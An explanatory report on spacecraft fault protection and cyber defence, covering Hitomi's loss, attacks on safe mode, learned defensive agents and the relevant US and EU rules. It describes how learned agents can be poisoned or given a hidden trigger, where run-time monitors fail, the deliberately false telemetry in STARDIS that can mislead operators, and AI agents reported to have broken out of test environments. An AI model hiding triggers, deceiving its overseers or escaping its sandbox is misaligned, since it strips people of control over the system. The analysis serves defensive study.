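Fault protection did not respond, because the monitor for the Sun's direction used the same wrong estimate. Hitomi had a separate Sun sensor, but it was accurate over only 20 degrees, and the telescope needed to point up to 30 degrees from its usual angle to the Sun. The project team therefore left the sensor out of the monitor to avoid needless interruptions to science. The designers also considered an automatic alarm for unused star tracker data, but they left this check to the ground operators and did not explain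 it to them properly.

### Three passes and a reversed thruster

Hitomi passed over a station in Spain at 05:49 and 07:31, and over one in Australia at 09:52. Telemetry from all three passes showed that the satellite was pointing the wrong way and had unusual temperatures, and the two daylight passes also showed low power. Staff were using the overseas stations only to measure the satellite's distance. No one was assigned to look for problems in the telemetry, and nobody responded. The evidence reached the ground in time, since the first pass came more than four hours before the fatal manoeuvre.

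Meanwhile the reaction wheels were storing more and more momentum. Magnetic coils normally drain it by pushing against Earth's magnetic field, but this requires a correct estimate of which way the satellite is facing, and the software's estimate was wrong. By the last pass the wheels held 112 newton-metre-seconds, against a limit of 120. When they exceeded the limit, Hitomi switched to a safe mode that uses thrusters to stop any rotation and find the Sun. JAXA estimates that this happened between 10:06 and 10:10, just after the pass ended, although another part of its report puts it during the pass.

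The thruster settings were wrong. Hitomi had extended a long instrument bench, which changed its balance, so a contractor had calculated new settings in late February. An operator had to copy 24 numbers from one software tool into another, changing the six negative values to positive. The operator was doing the job for the first time, had no manual and left the minus signs in. A colleague received a spoken request to run a simulation, but didn't learn that the new settings needed checking. JAXA did not notice the missing check, and an operator sent the settings to Hitomi on 28 February.

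JAXA explains the effect with simplified numbers. The software calculates a firing time for each of four thrusters and then, to save fuel, subtracts the lowest of the four values from all of them:

| Turn that the software requests | Calculated firing times | Firing times after the subtraction |
|---|---|---|
| Positive, with correct settings | 100, 0, 100, 0 | 100, 0, 100, 0 |
| Negative, with correct settings | 0, 100, 0, 100 | 0, 100, 0, 100 |
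| Negative, with the wrong signs | 0, −100, 0, −100 | 100, 0, 100, 0 |

The last row matches the first, so a request to turn one way fired the thrusters that turn the satellite the other way. A thruster cannot fire for a negative time, so a check for negative values would have caught the mistake. Instead, the fuel-saving step converted the negative times into plausible ones.

Hitomi had been turning at about 0.006 degrees a second. Its solar panels could withstand roughly 150 degrees a second and its extended bench 90 to 125, depending on the axis. JAXA estimates that they broke off at about 10:37, half an hour after safe mode began. The satellite missed its next scheduled contact at 16:40. It had cost $273 million, according to Scientific American's *What Killed Japan's Hitomi X-Ray Satellite?*

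Hitomi's wrong settings were on board for 27 days before the software used them, and SOHO's faulty command sequence had been in place for 16 months. Both errors affected functions that run only in special circumstances, so ordinary operations did not expose them. Requiring human approval at the last moment would probably not have saved Hitomi, because an operator who saw the satellite rotating and losing power would have had good reason to approve safe mode. Simulating the new settings in February would have helped far more.

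An earlier automatic response might also have saved Hitomi. JAXA describes a better design in which an independent wide-view Sun sensor triggers a safe mode when the satellite turns more than 30 degrees from its proper angle. Hitomi would have reached that angle after about 83 minutes, at around 05:33. The design would then have used the reaction wheels instead of the thrusters and cleared the false estimate. JAXA now wants its missions to judge a satellite's direction from Sun sensors, power or other direct measurements when star-tracker data are unavailable.

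### Safe mode as a target

An attacker who can send commands could copy any of these mistakes by pointing an antenna away from Earth, switching off a monitor, or planting a wrong sign in a thruster table and waiting for the next emergency. The Aerospace Corporation's SPARTA catalogue has a separate entry on the misuse of fault protection. That entry, *SV-AV-5*, describes attackers who study a spacecraft's thresholds and persistence timers so they can keep an attack just below the level that triggers a response, or combine several harmless-looking events to cause a safe mode when they choose.

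Persistence counts offer weak protection here because an attacker can hold a false condition for as long as the count requires. An attacker can also trigger safe mode repeatedly. If this happens once a week and each recovery takes two days, the mission loses 29% of its working time. Faster recoveries would reduce the loss but would encourage the haste that led to the loss of SOHO's safety function.

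An attacker can often tell from outside that a spacecraft has entered safe mode. The catalogue lists signs such as slower transmissions, longer passes, emergency requests for antennas and public notices. SOHO's team declared an emergency to get a 34-metre antenna 16 minutes after the first trigger. JPL published the date of Voyager 2's next reset while the spacecraft was still out of contact. Making such details public does little harm after an accident, but during an attack it would show the attacker when recovery steps were due.

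Forged commands can defeat a command-loss timer. If any valid command restarts it, an attacker with a stolen key could keep a seven-day timer from running out by sending one harmless command a week, while the rightful operators remained locked out. A better timer would restart only on a special command signed with a key that the everyday control system does not hold. An attacker can also jam genuine commands until the timer runs out, which might be the aim if the recovery switches on an older receiver or drops a security check.

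According to the catalogue, many designs accept a wider range of commands in safe mode, relax the checks on command timing or reset the counters that block replays. A replay counter rejects any command whose number is not higher than the last one accepted. If safe mode resets the counter to zero, an attacker who recorded old commands can send them again. Designers relax these checks to make a damaged spacecraft easier to command, but this also makes it easier for an attacker to command. The attacker's commands may also look like part of the recovery, at a time when the spacecraft is sending little telemetry.

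Operators can safely wait while a spacecraft is in safe mode only if that mode is at least as well protected as normal operation. Two days in safe mode would have given SOHO's operators time to think. But if safe mode relaxes authentication, a delay like that also gives an attacker more opportunities to send commands, perhaps from antennas in places where the owner has none.

### What a cyber-safe mode adds

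SPARTA's answer is a cyber-safe mode. Like an ordinary safe mode, it shuts down everything that is not essential. It differs in four main ways:

- Authentication and encryption stay on.
- The spacecraft starts from a "gold" copy of its software, after checking that the copy is genuine and unaltered.
- Hardware protects that copy so that nobody can modify it, including an attacker who controls the main computer.
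- The spacecraft can restore its other software to its state before the attack, alone or with help from the ground, and then plan a return to service with whatever equipment still works.

The Aerospace Corporation's *SV-CF-4* requires encrypted telemetry in every mode, which would make safe mode harder for outsiders to recognise. SPARTA also advises against any mode that turns off encryption on the command link, and says spacecraft should accept hazardous commands only after certain checks. On SOHO, such a check could have blocked the command to switch off Gyro B while Gyro A was not spinning.

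Version 3.2 of SPARTA ranks its defences by effectiveness, practicality and cost. ExecutiveGov reports that authentication enforcement is in the tier that suits nearly every mission. A mission that already authenticates commands in normal operation should therefore be able to do so in safe mode at little extra cost. Protected memory and a second copy of the software are harder to add and must be on board before launch.

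The requirements call for a spacecraft to enter cyber-safe mode under "conditions that threaten the platform". This wording sensibly covers both faults and attacks, so the spacecraft does not have to distinguish between them. If every serious problem led to the same protected mode, an attacker could not get weaker authentication by faking a fault. But each mission still has to decide which conditions are serious enough. If each recovery takes two days, the detector in the earlier example, with 315 false alarms a year, would keep a satellite in cyber-safe mode permanently. At 3.8 false alarms a year, the satellite would lose about eight days a year.

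Unalterable software creates a different problem when settings must change during a mission. Hitomi needed new thruster settings after its bench extended, so a single set fixed before launch would have been wrong from then on. Engineers could store two tested sets, one for before the extension and one for after, and let the spacecraft select one by measuring the bench's position. JAXA now prefers settings verified before launch and requires a simulator test for any others.

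A flaw in the protected copy is also permanent. If an attacker got in through a bug that the copy shares, restoring it removes the malicious software but leaves the bug. The Aerospace Corporation's *Complete compromise or corruption of running state* allows the spacecraft to refresh the software from approved, authenticated sources. A spacecraft could do this and still use unalterable memory by keeping a minimal permanent copy that only maintains power and communications and checks signatures, and loading newer software on top of it. A smaller permanent copy is likely to contain fewer flaws.

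Clean software on the main computer also cannot recharge a flat battery, replace spent fuel or remove malicious firmware from a radio or reaction wheel. It may depend on those parts to find the Sun, so the recovery software needs measurements from more than one source, such as the Sun sensor and the power from the solar panels.

Strict authentication can also lock out the owner. If the decryption unit fails, a spacecraft with no unencrypted mode will reject every genuine command, so it needs a backup unit and a set of reserve keys. Cyber-safe mode ends when the spacecraft receives authorised commands, and an intruder in the control centre may be able to send those too. Keeping the reserve keys offline would at least prevent the intruder from using them to end the recovery.

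## Learning agents as cyber defenders

A cyber-safe mode follows a script that engineers write before launch, so it works best against attacks they foresaw. Some researchers and officials want software that learns from thousands of simulated attacks which responses work, then chooses its own response.

### The argument from speed

A senior Pentagon official argued at CyberSat, a satellite-security conference, in November 2026 that the department and its contractors must adopt autonomous cyber defences in orbit. The official said that adversaries already use machine learning to find zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws that the software's maker does not yet know about (Waterman, *DoD Must Embrace Autonomous On-Orbit Cyber Defense, DoD CIO Official Says*).

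Defenders have traditionally waited to see an attack, collected its fingerprints and added them to their detectors. In Defense Daily's *ONCD Intelligence Lead Warns of AI Accelerating Cyber Attacks*, the intelligence lead of the White House cyber office expects AI to speed up attacks and argues that this cycle would then be too slow. Even without faster attacks, the cycle suits spacecraft badly. IT Brew points out that long delays in deep space can make it impractical to update those fingerprints regularly.

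Suppose operators need 30 days to write, test and upload a fix for a newly published flaw. If attackers need 60 days to exploit it, the fix arrives in time. But if AI cuts the attackers' time to five days, the satellite is exposed for 25 days, with no onboard script written to address the flaw.

Despite the warnings, nobody had publicly identified an AI-enabled attack on a space system as of March 2026, and no confirmed case seems to have emerged since. IT Brew reports that the 407 operations ETH Zurich counted in 2025 included ransomware and floods of traffic. Attackers used both long before they had AI. But an attacker who used AI only to find a flaw would probably leave no sign of it, so the lack of known cases is weak reassurance.

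AI systems have attacked computers on Earth. Edacheril Mathew, chief information officer of the US Defense Intelligence Agency, cites recent incidents at three AI companies in which systems broke out of their test environments (ExecutiveGov, *Intelligence Community CIOs Warn Autonomous AI Agents Are Reshaping Cyber Threat Landscape*). These probably include the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 700 of OpenAI's agents took part, according to METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Mission control centres run on ordinary networked computers, so such agents threaten the ground segment sooner than they threaten satellites.

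A fixed rule can respond to a fast attack as quickly as a neural network can, so a learning agent is worth having only if it handles situations its designers did not list. Such situations are very common on an office network. A spacecraft is more predictable, and the Aerospace Corporation's *Houston We Have Intrusion* (2026) counts this as an advantage for the defender, who can often describe normal command timing and program behaviour in advance. The case for learning is therefore stronger in the control centre than on board.

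Brian Hermann, who manages cyber programmes at the US Defense Information Systems Agency, wants AI to make some defensive decisions in real time, but he says the Defense Department isn't ready to allow this at scale. He also wants AI to take over 75 to 80% of operators' daily work, though he expects to need at least as many people as now, according to MeriTalk's *DISA Cyber Chief Sees AI Taking Over Up to 80% of Routine*. The National Reconnaissance Office, which runs America's spy satellites, has just given its new cyber office more than 600 staff and $250 million a year, Defense Daily's *NRO Official Details New Cyber Office With $250 Million Budget* reports.

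### How an agent learns to respond

Reinforcement learning trains software, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent observes a situation, takes an action, and receives a number called a reward. Over time, it becomes more likely to choose actions that lead to higher rewards.

Suppose an agent guards a satellite's payload computer between passes. The computer is either clean or compromised, but the agent sees only the alerts from a detector. It has four possible actions, with invented costs that count as negative rewards:

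- Wait. This costs nothing if the computer is clean and 100 points if it is compromised.
- Inspect. This costs 2 points in time and power, after which the agent chooses another action. The inspection flags 90% of compromised computers, but also 10% of clean ones.
- Restore the software from a clean copy. The interruption costs 10 points. One time in five the malware survives, which costs another 100.
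- Isolate the computer until the next pass. This costs 25 points and stops any damage.

If p is the probability that the computer is compromised, the expected cost is 100p for waiting, 10 + 20p for restoring and 25 for isolating. The figures for inspecting assume that the agent then makes the best choice:

| Probability of compromise | Wait | Inspect first | Restore | Isolate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
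| 0.3% | 0.3 | 2.3 | 10.1 | 25 |
| 20% | 20 | 10.2 | 14 | 25 |
| 90% | 90 | 26.1 | 28 | 25 |

The agent should wait in the first case, inspect in the second and isolate in the third. In the second case, a flag raises the probability to 69%, and the agent should restore the software. Without a flag, the probability falls to 2.7%, and the agent should wait.

The agent has to act on incomplete evidence because waiting is also an action, and it is the most harmful one if the computer is compromised. Even the inspection can't determine for certain whether it is.

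Nobody gives the agent this table. In one common method, it keeps an estimate Q of the total reward that each action will bring in each situation, and corrects the estimate after every attempt:

new Q = old Q + α × (reward + best Q in the next situation − old Q)

Here α sets how far one experience moves the estimate. Suppose α is 0.1 and the agent's estimate for inspecting starts at 0. The agent inspects, loses 2 points, finds nothing and reaches a situation where its best option is worth −2.7. The estimate moves from 0 to −0.47. After thousands of attempts, the estimate will settle near −10.2, which is the figure for inspecting at 20% with the sign reversed.

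The agent settles on this policy only if 20% of the alerts in the simulator are real. Attacks have to be frequent in training so that the agent sees enough of them, but real attacks are rare. By the earlier estimate for a good detector, 0.3% of alerts are real. An agent trained at 20% would still inspect after every alert and restore after every flag, losing an average of 3.1 points an alert, ten times what it would lose by waiting. With 315 false alarms a year, it would reload a healthy computer's software about 32 times. Designers can correct for this, but they have to guess the true rate of attacks because nobody knows it.

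### The CAGE challenges

Researchers compare learning agents for cyber defence mainly through the CAGE challenges, which defence scientists from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US started in 2021. Entrants train an agent to defend a simulated network, and the organisers score it against simulated attackers.

The second challenge, in 2022, used 13 computers in three linked groups. One attacker knew the network and headed directly for its most important server, while another explored one group at a time. The defender could analyse a computer, remove malware from it, restore it or set up decoys. It lost one point for each restoration, points for every computer the attacker controlled, and many more if the attacker disrupted the most important server. The small example above has much the same structure.

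Learning agents did well in this contest. Wolk, Applebaum and colleagues, whose entry came second, then tested their agents under changed conditions (*Beyond CAGE*, 2022). All the agents did worse on networks that differed from the training network, and against an unfamiliar attacker, even though that attacker was less efficient than the ones they had trained against. The agents had apparently learned the behaviour of particular opponents, which a real attacker has no reason to share.

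In the third challenge, which was closer to a satellite constellation, a group of drones had to keep a communications network running while malicious software already on some of them spread to others. In *Canaries and Whistles* (2023), Hicks, Mavroudis and colleagues report that rules written by experts beat their learning agents, but a mixture of the two did best. This is good evidence against replacing such rules altogether, at least where experts understand the system well.

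The fourth challenge, in 2024, assigned each of five defending agents its own part of a larger network. Later work on the challenge has made some progress with unfamiliar networks. Many earlier agents read the network as a fixed list of computers, so adding one computer could make them perform worse. In *Automated Cyber Defense with Generalizable Graph-based Reinforcement Learning Agents*, King, Bowman and Huang (2025) instead describe the network as a graph of connected items, and report that their agents could defend networks not used in training.

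That matters more on the ground than in orbit, because a ground network gains and loses computers every month, whereas a satellite's hardware stays the same after launch. Unfamiliar attackers are the harder problem for a satellite. CAGE also leaves out most of what makes satellites difficult to defend, such as eclipses, short passes and a power budget that a defensive action can exhaust.

### PACE: four layers to fall back through

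Two recent proposals are specific to satellites. The first, *Resilience Through Escalation* (Boumeftah, McKenzie-Picot and colleagues, 2025), borrows a planning method from American special forces. Before a mission, they name primary, alternate, contingency and emergency (PACE) ways of communicating, so that they have another if one fails. The paper applies the method to a whole satellite. The satellite works normally in the primary layer and with reduced performance in the alternate layer. In the contingency layer it concentrates on survival, and in the emergency layer it does little more than send a distress signal.

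Each layer contains several states, and a graph shows which moves between states are possible. Every move has a probability and a cost, such as energy or reconfiguration time. A threat score between 0 and 1 sets the basic probability of dropping a layer:

probability of dropping = threat score × maximum probability

The score can be the public severity rating of a known flaw divided by ten, so the reaction-wheel flaw that rated 3.3 would score 0.33. If the maximum were 0.5, the satellite would have a 16.5% chance of dropping a layer at each step. This use of the rating is doubtful because the rating measures how much harm a flaw could do, not whether anyone is exploiting it.

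Boumeftah and colleagues simulated a jamming attack 5,000 times for each of three versions. Each run lasted up to 12 steps, with a crisis at the second. The static version moves between states with fixed probabilities. The adaptive version adjusts the probabilities and costs to the strength of the jamming. The reward-based version usually picks the move with the highest value of

reward = usefulness of the new state − cost of the move

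and occasionally picks a move at random.

| Version | Ended in normal operation | Ended degraded | Ended in failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static | 23.4% | 52.4% | 24.2% |
| Adaptive | 35.1% | 47.7% | 17.2% |
| Reward-based | 82.0% | 8.7% | 9.3% |

With 5,000 runs, these figures would vary by chance by only about one percentage point. The comparison is not entirely fair, though, because the paper treats the static version, which moves between states at random, as equivalent to conventional redundancy. Conventional fault protection follows rules, such as switching to the backup radio if the main one fails. Much of the reward-based version's lead may therefore come from not acting at random, and a well-written script might have done just as well.

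The random moves would also be hard to justify on a real spacecraft. If one move in ten is random, a rate within the range the researchers tested, there is a 72% chance of at least one random move in 12 steps. Random moves help an agent that is learning, but this one applies a fixed formula to values its designers supplied. It also looks only one step ahead, so it could return to normal operation just before the jamming resumes.

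The researchers tested only jamming and left intrusions to future work. The results therefore provide little evidence of how the defence would perform against an attacker already inside the satellite's computer, which also runs the software that chooses the layer.

### STARDIS: slow analysis below, fast decisions above

The second proposal deals with a practical problem, which is that security scans compete with the mission for computing power. Xiao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *STARDIS*, divide the work by speed. The ground segment studies past data, estimates how often tasks arrive and does the heavy mathematics. It then sends a small set of parameters to the satellite, whose own scheduler makes a quick decision every 100 milliseconds:

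1. It schedules urgent mission tasks, such as relaying priority data.
2. It starts a scan if the expected security benefit exceeds the cost and there is enough spare capacity.
3. It gives what is left to routine work, such as compressing images.

In the simulation, this scheduler completed 98.2% of routine tasks and missed 0.02% of relay deadlines. A scheduler that took tasks in order of arrival completed 92.1% and missed 18.4% of the deadlines. One that always put scans first missed no deadlines but completed only 89.5% of routine tasks. The division of labour suits a satellite well, since the onboard part needs little computing and keeps working between passes. But the simulation covered only 2,000 steps, or 200 seconds, which is shorter than most passes, so it does not show how well the parameters would work over a gap of three hours or a week.

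An efficient schedule is also predictable. An attacker who intercepts telemetry could learn when the scanner is off and strike then, so Xiao and colleagues have the satellite send false information about its scanner. They choose what it sends using Bayesian persuasion, a method from economics for deciding what to reveal to someone who will act on it.

Two numbers from their simulation show how this works. The attacker starts out believing there is a 50% chance that the scanner is on, and attacks whenever that belief is below 55%. If the satellite always told the truth, the attacker would strike whenever the scanner was off, or half the time. Suppose instead that the satellite reports "on" whenever the scanner is on, and also in a fraction q of the periods when it is off. After hearing "on", the attacker's belief is

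0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5q) = 1 ÷ (1 + q)

This is at least 55% when q is at most about 0.82. The satellite could send false signals in 82% of the unguarded periods, and the attacker would strike only 9% of the time.

STARDIS allows less false telemetry than this because a limit keeps its signals believable. It also reserves false telemetry for times when the attacker's reception is good. At one setting of the limit, it reduced the attacker's gains by more than 35% compared with honest telemetry, and by 13.1% compared with deception that did not account for reception.

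The deception can also mislead operators, which the simulation does not measure. They read the same telemetry and already have trouble judging a satellite from a summary. If the reported security status is sometimes intentionally false, they need another way to learn the real one. Xiao and colleagues suggest sending sensitive logs through a neighbouring satellite. But if that channel is safe enough for the logs, it could also carry the scanner's real status, and the public telemetry could omit it. STARDIS also deliberately delays telemetry when the attacker's reception is good, which adds to the oversight delay.

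Deception is most useful when encryption is weak, and the researchers justify the attacker they model partly by noting that many satellites use weak or rarely changed keys. Better keys would be a simpler remedy for a new mission, but on an older satellite that cannot change its encryption, misleading an eavesdropper may be worth the confusion it causes.

In these studies, neither PACE nor STARDIS has run on a satellite or a flight computer, and neither learns during a mission. Xiao and colleagues leave online learning to future work. The US Air Force Research Laboratory is considering STAR-FISH, a programme for cyber-hardened satellites that may provide better measurements. According to Defense Daily's *Response and Recovery Time Two Criteria for AFRL STAR-FISH Effort*, the laboratory would judge proposals partly on how long a satellite takes to respond and recover.

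### Neural controllers that have flown

Learned software has already controlled a satellite's orientation, but not its cyber defences. On 30 October 2025, a neural network used the reaction wheels of the small German satellite InnoCube to turn it to a chosen direction during a nine-minute pass, according to the University of Würzburg. The team had trained the network by reinforcement learning in a simulator on Earth and uploaded it to the satellite. The network did so again in later tests. The Air Force Research Laboratory announced a flight of its own neural attitude controller in 2026.

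These flights showed that a small satellite's computer can run the kind of network a learned defender would use, and that a network trained entirely in simulation can work on real hardware. The second result is more impressive because simulators never match a spacecraft exactly.

Pointing a satellite is much easier to simulate than defending one. Reaction wheels follow the same physics in orbit as in the simulator, and engineers can measure how far the simulation differs from the real hardware. But an attacker can study the defender and change tactics, as the unfamiliar attacker in the CAGE tests did on a small scale. A satellite can also measure its pointing error many times a second, whereas a defending agent that isolates a computer may never get confirmation of whether there was malware on it.

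### Run-time assurance and where it stops working

Engineers can let an unproven controller operate a spacecraft if something simpler stands guard over it. Run-time assurance is a monitor, simple enough to verify thoroughly, that overrides a complex controller when it is about to leave set limits. It works in a loop:

1. The complex controller proposes an action.
2. The monitor predicts where the action would lead.
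3. If a simple backup controller could still keep the spacecraft within its limits from there, the monitor allows the action.
4. If not, the backup controller takes over.
5. Once the spacecraft is well inside its limits again, the complex controller gets another chance.

The third step is the important one, because a monitor that waits until the limit itself will act too late. Suppose a telescope must never point within 30 degrees of the Sun, and a neural controller is turning it towards the Sun at 0.5 degrees a second. The backup controller can slow the turn by 0.01 degrees a second every second. The angle it needs to stop is

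speed² ÷ (2 × braking rate) = 0.5² ÷ 0.02 = 12.5 degrees

The monitor must therefore take over at 42.5 degrees from the Sun. When the telescope is turning at 0.1 degrees a second, it stops within half a degree, so the monitor can wait until 30.5 degrees. If the measurements are right, operators can know that the telescope is safe without understanding the neural network. But a monitor that relied on Hitomi's false estimate of its rotation would have approved every action while the satellite drifted away from the Sun.

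Security decisions rarely have a limit, such as a stopping distance, that a monitor can check. Suppose an agent suspects that an intruder controls a ground station and proposes to reject the station's commands. Rejecting them protects the satellite if the agent is right, but stops the satellite from obeying its owner if the agent is wrong. To tell whether the rejection is safe, the monitor would have to know who controls the station, which is what the agent was trying to determine and which no onboard sensor measures.

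A monitor can still limit the consequences. For example, it could block any proposal to switch off the last working receiver or erase the protected copy of the software, so that the owner can regain control. But the agent could still spend hours obeying the wrong station and ignoring the right one, with each action passing the monitor's checks. Deciding how much freedom the agent should have within these limits is as much about dividing authority as about software.

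### Attacks on the agent itself

A learning agent gives attackers a new target. According to MeriTalk, Hermann worries mainly that an adversary could poison the AI or hijack its decisions.

Poisoning happens before launch or between updates. An attacker who can edit the simulator so that restoring software always fails will produce an agent that never restores it, but testing would quickly reveal this. A hidden trigger is harder to find. If an agent behaves well except that it always waits when a message contains one particular 32-bit value, a random test message has about one chance in 4.3 billion of exposing the flaw. Operators would do better to control who can change the training data and the simulator than to rely on tests to find the trigger.

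An attacker can also feed the agent misleading inputs without modifying it. The STARDIS scheduler handles urgent relay tasks before scans. In the simulation, each relay task takes 20% of the processor and a scan needs 15%, so five relay tasks at once would leave no room for a scan. A customer with permission to submit such tasks could prevent scans without breaking any rule. In the four-action example, an attacker who can trigger convincing alerts could make the agent repeatedly isolate a healthy payload. An attacker with a copy of the agent can search for such inputs on their own computers.

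If every satellite in a constellation uses the same agent, an input that fools one will probably fool them all. In ExecutiveGov, Mathew describes a similar risk for an intelligence network to which about 600 organisations connect. He argues that without clear limits, one AI system's actions could spread across all of them.

The update path is the most direct way to attack the agent, as it is for SpaceCOP's learned models. Signing each new agent would stop outsiders from replacing it, but would not help if someone had poisoned the agent before it was signed. The satellite should therefore keep the previous agent and be able to return to it.

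Operators can also run a new agent in shadow mode, in which it records the actions it would have taken but cannot carry them out. Hermann describes a similar path, in which people first review every rule the AI proposes and later allow some to take effect immediately. If an agent makes 300 proposals without a mistake, operators can be about 95% confident that its error rate on similar events is below 1%. The detector with 315 false alarms a year would prompt that many proposals in just under a year. But nearly all would be responses to harmless events, so the trial would show only that the agent leaves a healthy satellite alone. To find out how it handles an attack, operators would have to stage attacks on their own satellite, as Deloitte does with Deloitte-1.

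## What American and European rules ask for

Operators mostly decide how much freedom a defending agent gets. The main American and European rules cover encryption, monitoring and incident reporting, but they do not list the defensive actions a civil spacecraft may take on its own. The one European article that requires human oversight probably doesn't apply to most such agents.

### Positive control in Space Policy Directive 5

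The central American text is Space Policy Directive 5, *Cybersecurity Principles for Space Systems*, a memorandum that President Trump signed in 2020. It directs federal agencies to promote good security practice, but sets out only what private owners and operators "should" do. It creates no right that anyone could enforce against the government in court.

The memorandum defines positive control as the assurance that a spacecraft "will only execute commands transmitted by an authorized source", and will do so "in the proper order and at the intended time". This is stricter than the ability to command the spacecraft. Authentication covers only the source, so a satellite also needs protection against replayed commands. Neither measure would stop an intruder who has taken over the control centre, and the memorandum doesn't specify whether such a centre is still an authorised source.

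Taken alone, the definition would also allow a defender to lock out the owner, because a satellite that rejects every command never executes an unauthorised one. The memorandum partly addresses this by treating a failure to respond to authorised commands as a possible result of losing critical functions. A satellite that ignores a suspect ground station therefore serves the memorandum's aim of preventing unauthorised commands, but puts at risk the aim of keeping the satellite responsive to authorised ones.

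On detection, space systems "should be developed to continuously monitor, anticipate, and adapt". Since a space system includes the ground network, an operator could follow this advice without putting a detector on the spacecraft. Most of the equipment listed in the memorandum for intrusion detection, such as antennas, terminals and routers, is on the ground.

Under the memorandum, operators should plan their response so that "operators or automated control center systems can retain or recover positive control". This allows for automation in the control centre, but in the earlier example the control centre could not reach the low-orbit satellite for three hours. The memorandum neither requires nor forbids automatic recovery on board, and it does not reserve any decision for a person.

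Binding American requirements come mainly through government contracts. The US space industry has no single cybersecurity regulator, according to *Securing the Final Frontier*, an overview by the law firm Mayer Brown. But commercial operators must follow the rules of the Committee on National Security Systems if US military or intelligence agencies use their services, Air & Space Forces Magazine reports. Congress is considering a Satellite Cybersecurity Act, which has cleared committee for a third time, according to CYSAT. Mayer Brown says the act's guidelines for industry would be voluntary.

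### Zero trust and a satellite that reads its own logs

A zero-trust system checks each request rather than trusting a user, device or message because of its location in the network. KA-SAT's management segment granted trust based on network location, as most satellites' internal networks do.

The Defense Department adopted a zero trust strategy for its networks in 2022, and the Space Force is following Defense Department and Air Force requirements, according to Blessing in *Never Trust, Always Verify*. Space Systems Command's *SSCs Zero Trust Cyber Effort Has Mission in Mind* describes work with industry on an architecture that runs "from terrestrial assets to orbiting satellites". These requirements bind the military and, through contracts, its suppliers. For everyone else, CISA, the US government's civilian cybersecurity agency, offers only recommendations on zero trust in space, in its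 *Space Systems Security and Resilience Landscape* (2024).

On an office network, zero trust depends on a central service that collects logs and checks them for signs of trouble. A satellite with a slow link can't send its logs there, so the obvious adaptation is to analyse them on board and send down only alerts. This saves nearly all the bandwidth, but it requires operators to trust the satellite's analysis, which conflicts with the zero-trust principle. The satellite could also send a 32-byte cryptographic fingerprint of the log at each pass. If operators later downloaded the log, they could use the fingerprint to tell whether anyone had rewritten it since. The fingerprint would not reveal entries that an attacker had falsified before the satellite computed it.

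Zero trust also barely addresses human control. It determines who may give an instruction, and an approved user can be software as easily as a person. A satellite could verify every internal message and still let its defence software switch off the payload without human approval.

This is more serious in shared systems. Blessing describes the Space Force's interest in hybrid architectures, which combine military, civil and commercial satellites into one system. If a commercial satellite in such a system automatically suspended a partner whose behaviour looked suspicious, it could end a military service that the commercial satellite's owner didn't know about.

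### The weapons directive that leaves out cyber

Defense Department Directive 3000.09, the department's best-known rule on autonomy, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The version issued in January 2023 expressly excludes autonomous and semi-autonomous cyberspace capabilities, so it does not cover an autonomous cyber defender on a military satellite. It also excludes unarmed platforms, which include most satellites.

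The exclusion makes sense for software that restores a file or rejects a command, since neither is a use of force. It is harder to justify for software that could, on its own, change a satellite's orbit or transmit signals to disrupt an attacker's equipment. Those actions could affect other people's property, and the directive's review process would not apply to the software if it counted as a cyberspace capability.

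The directive is still a useful comparison because it exempts some supervised weapons from senior review when they defend against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle one by one. The military has therefore already accepted defence at machine speed in a limited setting. But an operator watches those weapons and can stop them, which nobody can do for a satellite between passes.

### Which defences come first

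The American guidance on priorities is also advisory. In March 2026, the Aerospace Corporation published SPARTA's ranking of defences, with support from the Department of Homeland Security. The foundational tier includes a software bill of materials, a list of every component in a program, and the top tier is for high-value spacecraft (Smith, 2026, *DHS S&T Highlights New SPARTA Resources for Defending Spacecraft Against Cyberattacks*).

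A detector with its own processor is harder for an attacker to disable than one that shares the main computer, but it is likely to score worse because the ranking takes account of practicality, including size, weight and power. A designer who followed the scores alone might therefore choose the weaker arrangement. The ranking can help designers decide which defences to pay for, but it does not specify when a defence may act without a person.

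One of SPARTA's sample requirements does give a decision to a named role. If a mission leaves out a monitoring function it had planned, the "Authorizing Official", who accepts security risks on the organisation's behalf, has to sign off on the result, according to the Aerospace Corporation. The requirement covers gaps in monitoring, so a mission that adopted it would still need a similar sign-off for the actions its software is allowed to take.

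The United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand issued joint guidance on low-orbit satellite communications in March 2026. It calls for continuous monitoring, comprehensive audit logs and intrusion detection, Infosecurity Magazine reports.

### IEEE 3536 and design by component

The engineering association IEEE (2026) approved a new technical standard, IEEE 3536-2026, in March and published it in July. The standard defines "a component-level technical design process" for secure space systems. CYSAT notes that compliance is voluntary, though a customer could require it in a contract.

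A process standard sets out how engineers reach a design and may let them choose the defences. IEEE assigns security controls to a companion standard, P3349, with modules for the ground system, the spacecraft, the link and their integration. Detailed requirements for detection, response and recovery would fit better there, but P3349 is still unpublished. A buyer who asks for compliance with 3536 cannot yet assume that the satellite will have an intrusion detector or a cyber-safe mode.

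*Kise-Manitow's Hand in Space* (2025), a study of the Gateway station planned for lunar orbit, gives an example of designing by component, though its method may differ from IEEE's. Engineers define the scope, break each system into components, and identify where and how an attacker could reach each one. They then choose design principles, redesign the weak components and write the security requirements.

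Applying this kind of analysis to an automatic defender would expose a risk that a list of controls might miss. If the defender turns off a payload by sending a message over the satellite's internal network, malicious software on that network could forge that message. Engineers could then require the payload's power switch to accept commands only from the defender and the ground. The analysis would still not establish how much confidence is required before the defender acts.

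### NIS2 stops at the ground station

NIS2, the European Union's main cybersecurity directive, is law, and member states apply it through national legislation. According to Mayer Brown, in the space sector it covers operators of ground-based infrastructure that supports space services, and separately it covers communications providers. It generally exempts companies with fewer than 50 staff and no more than €10 million in turnover, though not communications providers. A start-up with one imaging satellite may therefore have no duties under NIS2.

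Companies covered by the directive must manage their cyber risks, which includes handling incidents, keeping backups and securing their suppliers. The directive's definition of incident handling covers detection, containment and recovery, but it doesn't specify whether software or people should do them. A company's management must, however, approve and oversee the security measures, and Mayer Brown warns that board members may be personally accountable for failures.

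Under the directive, a company must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of a significant incident, and a fuller notification within 72 hours. If a satellite's alert is delayed three hours until the next pass, the company still has plenty of time. But if reports stay on board until someone requests them, an alert could be delayed for days. The directive does not make clear whether a company is aware of an incident that only its satellite has recorded.

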